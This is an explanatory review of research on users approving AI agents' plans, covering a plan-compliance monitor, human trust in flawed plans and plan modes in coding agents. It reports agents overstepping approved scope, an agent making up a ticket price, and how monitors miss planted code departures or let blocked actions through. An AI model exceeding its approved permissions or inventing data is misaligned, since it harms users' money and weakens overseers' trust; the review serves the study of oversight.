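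LivePlan blocks an action if the agent is about to patch code it has not located, finish without a patch, or submit a patch it has not tested. It also blocks repeated loops. For lesser problems, such as more than seven steps in a row in the same phase, it only gives advice. This is either a stock message or a stronger model's suggestion for the next step, which is offered at most once every five steps.

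These are the results on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to skip a phase | Solved alone | Solved with LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | 21.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.9% | 13.2% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.9% | 52.5% | 58.0% |

MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest of the three, almost never tried to skip a phase. If the same holds for today's best models, skipped phases will be a minor problem, and departures from the plan within a phase, such as patching in a way the user had ruled out, will matter more.

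Much of the gain came from the stronger model's advice. With stock messages alone, the improvement was only 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points. The timing of the advice also mattered. A version that asked the stronger model for advice every five steps, whether or not anything was wrong, solved fewer tasks than LivePlan. It also caused 44 failures on tasks that the agents had solved alone, compared with 11 for LivePlan. In one such failure, the agent had just found the faulty code when it received advice to keep looking.

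Agents also followed their plan more closely with LivePlan, mainly because they skipped fewer phases and did them in a better order. But LivePlan could not ensure that they carried out good advice. In one run, the adviser correctly identified all five parts of a fix. MiniMax-M2.5, which had fixed the same bug without help, made some of the changes, later decided that one of them was wrong, reversed it and submitted an incomplete patch.

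A monitor like this could protect an approved plan, but its rules would have to change. After blocking five actions in a row, LivePlan lets the next one through so that the run doesn't stall. That is reasonable for edits to a disposable copy of some code, but if a booking agent kept trying to pay too early, its sixth attempt in a row would go through.

Departures inside a phase are harder to detect. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find places where code departed from its specification. The researchers planted five such changes in each project and made sure that all the existing tests still passed. One change required answers to be similar rather than to match exactly, which alters what a test score means. None of the eight models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any of the task's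 three measures. Organising the evidence for the models in advance helped in most cases. A monitor that performs at this level could point a reviewer to some of these changes, but it would be unwise to assume that an agent had kept to its plan because the monitor found nothing.

### Should an agent follow a bad plan?

It is easy to object that nobody wants an agent to follow a bad plan, and the evidence partly supports this. In the study of plan compliance, the four models between them consistently fixed 31 bugs without a plan that they had not fixed with one. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the plan had required a test to reproduce the bug, the agent had written a wrong test, and it had then spent the run trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. (The models may also have remembered some of these fixes from training.)

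Following a plan can even do harm. In the LivePlan study, another system had an adviser model write a new plan for a bug that the agent had already fixed. The plan sent the agent to a file that didn't exist, and the agent spent ten steps looking for it and ended the run without a patch. Aviation researchers call a similar human mistake "plan continuation error", in which a crew carries on with a plan that no longer fits the situation. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using compliance as a warning signal, not as a target to maximise.

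But these cases come from bug fixing, where tests show whether a departure from the plan was a good idea and a failed attempt does little harm. The traveller has no such test, so if the agent decides that a flight on the 10th is better than the one on the 9th, she finds out whether it was right only after it has paid. Her approved plan also both describes how to do the task and gives the agent permission to do certain things with her money and her name, so a departure can improve the method and still go beyond what she permitted.

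The Reddit reports suggest that users care whether agents follow their plans. They contain 763 complaints about agents that left the expected course and only 35 about agents that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. These counts probably overstate the difference, since a user whose agent followed an outdated plan may notice only the bad result and complain about that. Still, they give little support to the idea that users mainly want agents to depart from plans more freely.

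Agents should therefore have wide freedom in how they carry out a task and very little freedom to change what they have permission to do. For example, when booking a trip, an agent should use a better search method if it finds one, but if it finds a better trip than the one approved, it should propose the change and wait for approval.

### Which departures should reopen an approval

Asking the user to approve every departure from the plan would bring back the action prompts that plan approval was meant to replace. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a new tool call should need no further approval if it stays within the scope of a decision the user has already made, and that anything that expands the agent's access should go to the user as a separate request.

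*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) applies a similar test to finished runs. The auditor has to name the permission that covers each change the agent made. An approved plan covers edits within its named scope, including edits to a file that the planned work obviously touches. Approval of an earlier, different piece of work doesn't count as permission, and neither does the agent's belief that the user "clearly wanted" the change. Asking after the change doesn't count either, even if the change was small and correct.

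Both tests concern permission, but for the traveller it also matters whether she can undo the result. Suppose she has approved a plan to book a direct flight on the 9th for about $2,000, after comparing refundable fares. This is how a sensible rule might treat what happens next:

| After approval | Ask her again? |
|---|---|
| The agent searches a second website | No, because nothing changes |
| It picks the seat before the bag | No, because she can remove both until it pays |
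| It skips the comparison of refundable fares | Yes, before it pays, unless it goes back and compares them |
| Only flights with a connection are left | Yes, before it pays for one |
| It wants to send her passport number to a hotel | Yes, before it sends anything |
| The fare rises to $2,600 | Yes, before it pays |

In the last row, the agent has followed the plan, but the plan is out of date. The agent's compliance score would be perfect, even though the traveller agreed to a price that no longer exists. An approval should reopen when the agent is about to make something permanent that differs from what she accepted in a way she would care about, whether the difference comes from the agent's actions or from a change in circumstances.

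The agent can wait until just before payment to tell the user that it skipped a comparison, along with any other changes, because the omission does no harm while the agent is filling in the form. But it needs to raise the passport number before sending it, because sending it is irreversible.

The agent shouldn't be the only judge of whether a departure from the plan matters. An agent that switches to a flight it rates as better will probably also predict that the user would agree. A program outside the agent can compare the date, price and recipient with the approved values before each payment or message, without having to interpret the agent's reasons. LivePlan checks for a missing phase in much the same way.

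Whether an agent follows its plan matters most when approving the plan also removes later prompts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepting a plan can switch the session to an automatic mode, in which a classifier helps decide what the agent may do without asking. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that this mode is not a guarantee and that approving a plan does not permit every method of carrying it out. But the user may hear nothing more until the work is finished.

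The traveller's five-line plan has no date or price in it, so no program can check whether a payment matches it. For a program to detect deviations from the plan, her approval has to include the few facts she would refuse to change, such as the date and the highest price she will pay. The agent can work out the rest as it goes.

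## How readily people trust a plausible but flawed plan

Even if an agent follows its plan exactly, approving the plan protects the traveller only if she can tell a good plan from a bad one. People seem to find this very hard. In the main experiment on the question, participants trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones. They were also much more likely to doubt the worst plan after the agent had carried it out than before, when their doubts could still have prevented the damage.

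### Six everyday tasks

In a study by He and colleagues, 248 people received the same six requests: exchange currency, pay off a credit card, book a TV repair, set some alarms, book flights and plan a week in Japan. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote a plan for each request. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved, but participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result.

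The experiment varied participants' involvement in planning and in execution. Roughly half the participants could edit each plan before it ran, and the rest had to use it as the agent wrote it. Roughly half of each group then supervised the execution and could accept, correct or replace every action. For the others, the agent ran by itself. Each of the four resulting groups had 60 to 64 people.

Three of the plans were flawed. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and also sell 5,000 dollars. The plan described both trades in detail but put them under one main step. The agent turned each main step into a single action, so it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. In the card-payment task, the user identified the card only by its last five digits, and the plan had no step for looking up the full number. The repair plan ended with a step to notify the user, but the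 agent had no tool for doing so.

At the planning stage, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, including the edited ones. A plan rated 1 missed part of the request, and one rated 2 covered the request but broke the format, as the currency plan did. A 3 meant that at least one step pointed to the wrong action, a 4 that details were missing or wrong, and a 5 that nothing was. If *Q* is this rating, the score for calibrated trust in a plan is

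1 if the answer is yes and *Q* = 5, or the answer is no and *Q* < 5; otherwise 0

Between 75% and 97% of people scored 1 on the three sound plans, depending on the task and the group, but only 3% to 27% did on the three flawed ones. The average over all six plans was 50%, the same score someone would get by trusting every original plan without reading it.

The pattern is clearest among the 127 people who could not edit, because their plans kept the original ratings. Converting their scores back into yes and no answers shows that they trusted the flawed plans 87% of the time and the sound ones 87% of the time, so their detection rate was 13%. Across all participants, the correlation between a plan's quality and whether people trusted it was 0.056, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

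All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so caution alone might have lowered trust in them. Participants who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less (a correlation of −0.293), but they evidently weren't more cautious about the flawed plans in particular.

### What editing and supervision changed

Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Editing raised the currency plan's average rating from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4 and its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. Splitting the main step in two was enough to fix the plan, but most people did not do this.

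Editing also made good plans worse. The three sound plans started at 5.0 and ended between 4.3 and 4.8 on average. For the alarms, this lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% among people who did not supervise the execution, and from 89% to 82% among those who did. People deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them, and one complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed". They may have removed some details the agent needed to fill in its actions.

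Supervision helped on one task, the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Among people with unedited plans, 23% of supervised runs succeeded, compared with 6% of unsupervised ones. In the currency task, supervision without editing made no difference. All 64 people in that group failed because the interface did not let them add the missing trade once the plan was running.

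Across all six tasks, people who could both edit and supervise got the right result 56% of the time, compared with 54% for people who could do neither. Involvement made people less confident, but neither kind improved calibration, so people were no better at telling which plans to doubt. Editing also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervision increased effort.

### Was the trust misplaced?

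The calibration score counts every plan below the top rating as one to distrust, but participants were judging whether the plan would produce a correct outcome, and an imperfect plan can. The 63 people who neither edited nor supervised allow a more direct comparison:

| Task | Plan rating | People who trusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
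| TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Because the card-payment plan lacked a step, the score counts 79% of these people as wrong for expecting the agent to succeed, although it succeeded 78% of the time anyway. For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the score counts 81% as right to trust a plan that nearly always failed. In fairness to them, the plan said the agent would show the user some routes and ask which one to take, and nothing in it suggested that the agent would choose by itself.

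The dividing line between ratings of 4 and 5 seems to be in the wrong place. Across all groups, plans rated 1 or 2 led to a correct result 1.8% of the time, plans rated 3 or 4 did so 59% of the time, and plans rated 5 did so 66.7% of the time. A line between 2 and 3 would have separated plans that almost always failed from plans that succeeded more often than not, while the line between 4 and 5 mostly separates plans with similar success rates.

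This weakens the claim that up to 97% of people misjudged a flawed plan. But the broader finding, that trust varied much less than the success rate, doesn't depend on the score. Across the six tasks, the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%, while the share of people who trusted the plan stayed between 79% and 94%.

The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust. The original plan never worked, yet 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it. The flaw was unusual, though, because anyone reading the plan as ordinary English would find both trades in it. The tutorial had explained that each main step became one action, so participants had the information they needed, but the task partly tested whether they remembered this rule about the software. A current agent would probably make both trades.

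He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted the execution. In the currency task, 48% of the unsupervised group doubted the execution, compared with 11% who had doubted the plan. Among supervisors without editing, doubt rose from 20% to 44%. People judged the same failure much more accurately once they could see a result, although about half still trusted a run in which one of the two trades had never happened. By then, an agent with a real account would already have bought the 10,000 euros.

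### Choosing between two plans

People might judge a plan better when they can compare it with another. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, wrote plans for people to follow in answering 300 maths and trivia questions, with two plans for each question. The 126 participants chose between the two plans for a question, picking the one they thought would help them answer faster and more accurately. The software then gave them one of the two at random, along with a calculator or a search tool, and they had three minutes to find the answer. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

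A skilled person can succeed with a poor plan, so comparing average results would be unfair to plans that happened to go to weaker participants. The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions together. If θ is a person's skill and β is the difficulty of a question with a particular plan, the chance of a correct first answer is

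σ(γ(θ − β))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and γ sets how sharply the chance depends on skill. When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and if γ is 1, a plan that makes the question one unit easier raises it to 73%. A similar equation covers the time taken. When two plans are for the same question, the plan with the lower β is more helpful.

The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, where chance would give 50%. Some of this poor agreement must be noise. Each plan had only about seven attempts on average, so the "more helpful" label was sometimes wrong, which pulls the agreement towards 50%. Balepur and colleagues also made a comparison that does not depend on these labels. Because the software assigned plans at random, they could compare people who received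 the plan they had chosen with people who received the one they had rejected. The two groups did about equally well.

The traveller needs a plan that works for the agent. The researchers also had a GPT-4o agent follow the same plans, and people's preferences matched the plan that worked better for the agent on 55.3% of the maths questions and 49% of the trivia questions. However, people were choosing plans for themselves and might have chosen differently for an agent.

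The stakes were also lower than in plan approval. The researchers had checked the plans beforehand, and most were workable, so choosing the worse one usually made people a little slower or less accurate. The study is therefore better evidence of how people rank decent plans than of whether they catch a dangerous one. The two skills may well differ, but people who can't predict which plan will work better for them are unlikely to be good at spotting one that will fail.

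### Finished work with a hidden fault

A finished result gives a reviewer more to examine than a plan does. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a fault the researchers had planted in the other two. The researchers warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Before submitting the code, participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

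Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the study has results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they had missed a fault as when they had fixed it. The share of people who fixed a fault ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% describes these particular faults and isn't a general detection rate.

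In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did something beyond the required checks, but often it could not have exposed the fault. For example, one task was to add up a customer's approved charges, refunds and cancellations, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should come to zero.

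Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got. In 23 cases the review stayed generic, with participants doing things like asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 cases participants tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the fault. In five of the 35, the participant saw the evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

The traveller has fewer ways to check a plan than the programmers had to check code. She cannot run it on an example to see whether it books the wrong date, so she can only read it and think about what might go wrong. The programmers could run examples, had been warned about the checks and had plenty of time, but they still missed most of the faults.

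Because the faults were planted, the study's findings also depend less on the age of the model. A better agent would make fewer such mistakes, but people would have the same trouble finding those that remained. The findings may still somewhat understate how often people catch faults in professional work, because the tasks were short exercises with nothing at stake. One participant said they would have checked a serious task more.

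### Why plausible plans persuade

He and colleagues suspect that people trusted the flawed plans because they looked right. The plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of each request. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it because nobody saw a less polished version of the same plan.

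Some indirect evidence suggests that a plan's appearance affects how much people trust it. Balepur and colleagues found that people preferred plans with fewer steps. For maths questions they also preferred less varied wording, which tends to make a plan look more structured, and for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. These features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in preferences, but no more than about 5% of the variation in how much the plans helped. In one pair, every participant chose a neatly structured plan that gave the wrong answer over a correct plan with a redundant final step that rounded the result.

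Those are correlations, and the features account for only a small part of people's choices. Shorter plans did help with trivia, so preferring them was not always a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which chatbot users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. None of the plan experiments described here tested this by giving people the same faulty plan in polished and clumsy wording, though it would be easy to do.

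People can also accept a wrong answer because the agent's procedure seems reasonable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent, running on GPT-4o, had answered questions correctly. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

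The difference is weak evidence that seeing a sensible procedure makes people less watchful. Each display came with different questions, and only two of the answers for each were wrong, so the questions themselves could explain the gap. If the effect is real, plan approval would probably be especially vulnerable to it, because a plan contains a procedure but no results.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people trust flawed plans because they don't think hard enough about them. The 214 participants reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if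 the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group clicked a button to proceed.

The group that identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, significantly fewer than the group given the what-if question but not significantly fewer than the control group, which had no prompt. Participants found the what-if question more helpful. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the first: the odds of accurate feedback in the group that identified assumptions were 0.45 times those in the control group. The two analyses also give conflicting results on whether faulty plans were harder to judge than sound ones, so one of them may have the outcome coded backwards. Until that is clear, the results from Ghosh and colleagues give little reason to expect that a thinking prompt will make people good at finding flaws.

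### What the reviewer doesn't know

Even careful readers can miss some flaws if they lack the right knowledge. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The study also could not assign people to skill levels at random. But better results with more skill make sense, because finding the refund fault requires thinking of refunds as something that could go wrong.

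Experience with AI did not have the same effect. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between how much people used AI agents and how many faults they fixed. In the daily-assistant experiment, people with more experience of language models trusted the assistant more, but their trust in its plans was no better calibrated. At least for mistakes about travel, knowing how fares work would probably help the traveller more than knowing how agents work.

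Familiarity with a subject can also mislead people. One maths question from Balepur and colleagues asked how many three-point shots a basketball player averaged per game if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots in each. One plan was to work out the points from three-point shots over all 15 games and then divide. The other was to divide first and work with 23 points a game. Most people preferred the first plan, perhaps because it follows the usual advice to add up before dividing. Only 30% of those who used it got the answer right, compared with everyone who used the second.

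In other cases, nobody could have spotted the problem by reading the plan. One trivia question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. People preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when one of them tried it, the search tool returned a page about something else. The other plan split the search into two smaller ones, and everyone who used it succeeded. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans and found that most errors came from carrying out a correct step badly. A plan with no incorrect steps can still be bad if its steps are easy to get wrong, which is hard to see without trying them.

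People do not always act on a problem they notice. In another part of their research, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants ask an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and made up an estimate, which only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" even after seeing that the agent was not using the official website and remarking that this defeated the purpose.

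### Finding out that the agent was wrong

The explanation with the best experimental support is that people keep trusting an AI system until they learn that it has made a mistake. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. Each participant's assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the rest never did.

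| | Assistant always right | Assistant always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answers | persuaded 67% of the time | persuaded 21% of the time |
| People did not learn them | persuaded 38% of the time | persuaded 48% of the time |

Without the answers, people were no better at resisting an assistant that was always wrong than one that was always right. When they had the answers, they adjusted quickly. Trust mostly started high and fell when the assistant made mistakes, rather than building up as it proved reliable. In one of the experiments, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

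These questions were deliberately difficult. In a trial run, people got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so they knew little that could help them judge the assistant's arguments. Jones and colleagues found that true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people had been very confident of their first answer, which fits the evidence that knowing the subject helps. An assistant that argues its case in conversation may also be more persuasive than a written plan. People followed the assistant less often when it stated an answer without arguing for it.

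Feedback also helped the programmers, though less decisively. After three tasks they saw which of their solutions were wrong, and their success rate on silent faults rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though some of this could be practice. The effect of seeing the agent fail may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. One participant in the study's preliminary interviews described a similar lapse in attention: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Still, only six people had a correct task in between, so this result is a hint at most.

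Plan approval offers very little feedback of this kind. When the traveller approves a plan, nothing has happened yet that could show her it is wrong. If the mistake leads to an irreversible payment, she finds out only when she has lost the money.

The experiments on plans all used models from 2024 or earlier, and today's agents would write better plans for the same tasks. Accepting a plan without reading it closely is therefore safer, because fewer plans are wrong, but people are probably no better at finding the wrong ones. The remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler than a missing card number, and a traveller who rarely sees mistakes gets less practice at spotting them.

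## Reviewing and editing a plan before it runs

In the experiment on six everyday tasks, the agent wrote each plan before looking anything up. Coding agents now have plan modes, in which the agent first reads the project and asks questions, but should change nothing until the user approves its plan. A booking agent could likewise search for flights before planning, then show the traveller a plan that includes a flight and its price. This would give her much more to check, but experienced users of plan modes often skim what they approve.

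### Plan modes in coding agents

In plan mode, Claude Code reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, it can't edit the project until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The user can approve the plan and let the agent continue in automatic mode, approve it but review each edit, ask for changes, or rewrite the plan in a text editor. Shift+Tab normally switches between modes, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan, so a user could approve it by accident.

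A course from Anthropic includes a sample plan for a web page that shows the status of claims. The plan names three files, gives the order of work, and notes the risk that one of the systems accepts only 50 requests per second. It ends with the evidence that will show the work is complete: tests covering four claim states and a screenshot matching the approved design. A reviewer can check far more in this plan than in a step like "Choose the best flight". The course recommends reviewing at this point because changing direction still only means editing a document.

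Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar mode, which OpenAI recommends for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. Vaughan (2026), in *Planning Mode in Practice*, considers planning mode a waste of time for a fix in a single file. Cursor's *Plan Mode*, part of a code editor with a built-in agent, lets the user edit the plan as a file or through chat and then click to build it. If the result is wrong, Cursor recommends undoing the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again, which is often faster than correcting the agent's work. This works only if the user can undo the changes, so it would not help the traveller after payment.

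Reviewing a plan repeatedly can be tiring before any work begins. In *Adjusting Codex plan mode*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that Codex rewrote the whole plan after every small correction, even when told to leave the rest alone. The user had to reread it all each time and wanted to see only the changes.

### How much an approval means

Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, provide a rare record of how often people approve plans at work. They studied HULA, a coding agent built on GPT-4 that the software company Atlassian tried out on its own engineers' tasks. HULA first lists the files it expects to change, and the engineer can correct the list. It then writes a plan for each file, which the engineer can edit, regenerate or approve, and only after that does it write code. This is what happened to the tasks during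 two months in 2024:

| Stage | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer submitted the code for review | 95 | 25% |
| Colleagues accepted the code | 56 | 59% |

The 82% approval rate is weak evidence that the plans were good. Engineers risked very little by approving a plan, because they could look at the code and discard it, and three quarters of the time they took the code no further. Some of that code may have implemented a good plan badly. But only 41% of 109 surveyed engineers who had used HULA to generate code agreed that its planned changes matched the task, and only 36% agreed that the changes matched how they would have done it themselves. The survey covered HULA in general, so it doesn't measure how many of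 the 433 approvals were mistakes.

A separate test on 369 past Atlassian tasks, with no engineer involved, also suggests that many plans had problems. On average, HULA identified 30% of the files that engineers had changed. The plans in the trial were probably better, since engineers could correct the list of files and add detail to the task description, but it would be surprising if 82% of them had been right.

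HULA later improved, or at least came into wider use, since Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports about 900 accepted pieces of code. Approval rates also differ between products. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, according to data covered in the next section.

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners and found that six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them through with little review. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result.

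Those reasons are sensible when the result is code but poor when the plan ends in a non-refundable payment, and a habit formed on code may carry over. Even with code, one practitioner lost 30 minutes during a deployment because of a section of the plan they had not read. Another had confirmed so many requests that they had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The researchers found the ten practitioners through their own professional networks, so the numbers are weak evidence of how common these habits are.

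### What a plan can reveal

Reviewing a plan is most useful when the user knows something the agent does not. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which a person and a web-browsing agent agree on a plan before the agent starts, a process called co-planning. If the request is unclear, the agent asks a question. It then lists its steps in plain English, and the user edits them directly or by message until satisfied. In one example, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The request is clear and the plan is reasonable, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own shop sells the official charger can change the plan in seconds.

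The traveller could just as easily correct a misread goal or, if she thinks of it, add a missing requirement. A wrong assumption is harder to spot because the agent may plan around it without writing it down. For example, the agent might assume that she can travel on either the 9th or the 10th.

Mozannar and colleagues estimated how much a person's help improves an agent's results by having language models play the user. On 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, the agent alone answered 30.3% correctly. It answered 51.9% correctly when the simulated user had a human-written solution plan, and 42.6% when the simulated user had no plan but ran on a stronger model than the agent.

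It isn't clear how much of this gain came from planning. In the 51.9% result, the simulated user also helped during execution on 10% of the questions and supplied the final answer on the 18% where the agent had none. The simulated user was a language model, so it read every plan it received, which many people don't do. The result is better read as an estimate of what knowledgeable, attentive help could add.

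When twelve people used Magentic-UI, they often edited its plans, mostly to add their own preferences. Many found that the agent followed the plan faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had not incorporated their changes. Participants also had little experience to judge the plans by, and one admitted to being "quite lenient on the plans" because the system was new to them.

Other faults in the same study appeared only once the agent was working. The agent used Monday's prices when a participant had asked for a weekend day, and it looked for hotels in a blog post instead of on a booking site. A plan with a step for finding prices or hotels would look right in both cases. If a booking agent searched before it planned, the traveller could spot a wrong flight in the plan, but not a misspelt surname or a later rise in the fare, so the traveller still needs to check the booking just before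 payment.

Some facts are missing because the agent never looked in the right place. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues described a plan that relied on a connection between two systems. A network restriction made the connection impossible, but it was recorded only deep in another team's documentation. Another practitioner said that some constraints exist only "in someone's head". A reviewer who knows about the restriction can catch the mistake, but the plan looks complete to anyone else because it doesn't show where the agent stopped looking.

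### Returning to the plan during the work

If some faults appear only after a plan starts, the user may need to change it while it runs. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) tested a system that allows this. Cocoa puts an editable plan inside a researcher's document, for tasks such as finding and comparing papers. Each step is assigned to the agent or the user, and the user can reassign it with a click. The agent can run the whole plan or pause after each step, but it always stops at the user's steps. The user can also correct the result of a step, for example by removing irrelevant papers, before the agent uses it in the next one. If the user changes a step so much that the later steps no longer make sense, the agent replaces them.

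Editing the plan therefore also sets the later checkpoints. In a system like this, the traveller could keep the step "Choose the best flight" for herself. The agent would search, show her the flights and wait for her choice.

In a lab study, 16 researchers worked on questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat window connected to the same GPT-4o agent. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for chat, a significant difference. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps and added 12. Several ran the plan one step at a time so that an early mistake would not affect everything after it.

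The chat window had no editable plan, so the study can't separate the value of reviewing a plan in advance from that of changing it midway. It also measured control rather than how many errors people caught. A literature search is a low-stakes test too, because the agent can redo a bad step.

Most participants in the lab gave nearly every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and some because they were short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, such as deciding on the main idea or writing an argument. People may need to work with an agent for a while before they know which steps to keep, so a single session probably understates how useful this control can be.

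Magentic-UI also asks the user for approval when it has to replan, separately from its guard for irreversible actions. Three participants found it excessive to ask for a change and then have to approve the new plan that contained it. An agent could avoid this by asking for approval only when the new plan goes beyond the change the user requested.

### A plan written for the reviewer

Waypoint, a code editor extension that Felder and colleagues built after their interviews, is the most direct attempt so far to fix shallow plan review. It changes both how the agent writes a plan and how the user responds to it. The plan starts with what the work will and won't include, and which sources the agent could not reach. The agent then marks each important assumption and gives the evidence for it, or notes that there is none. It also explains unusual decisions and lists the alternatives it rejected.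 Each phase ends with acceptance criteria, yes-or-no conditions that show whether the work is complete. Technical details stay hidden until the reviewer opens them.

A trip plan in this format might mark "You can travel on the 9th or the 10th" as an assumption without evidence. The plan might also list a total cost of no more than $2,000 as a criterion.

The reviewer can attach a comment to any part of the plan, edit the text, reject an assumption or decision, and add or remove criteria. Anything the reviewer does not reject counts as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this because they feared that making people confirm each assumption would lead to the same automatic clicking that the interviews had revealed.

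They compared Waypoint with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Each of the 16 participants planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with each method. One feature was a trash folder for deleted bookmarks and the other was a way to reorder bookmarks by hand. Participants reviewed each plan until they thought the agent could carry it out alone, and agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without any help. These are the main results:

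| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Requests about what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Requests about how the plan was presented | 7 | 12 |
| Instructions about the agent's way of working | 2 | 8 |
| All requests, questions and comments | 83 | 54 |
| Average time for review and revision | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Traceable commitments carried out | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |
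| Trust in the planning tool (out of 5) | 3.81 | 3.25 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.88 | 3.38 |

Participants made more comments with Waypoint, and a larger share of them concerned the substance of the work. Tests and evidence accounted for 24% of comments, up from 11%, and the behaviour of the software for 18%, up from 13%. The plan's format apparently left people with less tidying up to request. But participants also spent more than twice as long on the process, including the time the agent took to revise the plan, and they might have found more to say about an ordinary plan too if they had spent that long on it.

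Even with Waypoint, some participants did not review plans carefully. Participants made no requests or comments in seven of the 32 sessions, and they sent plans back 21 times with each method.

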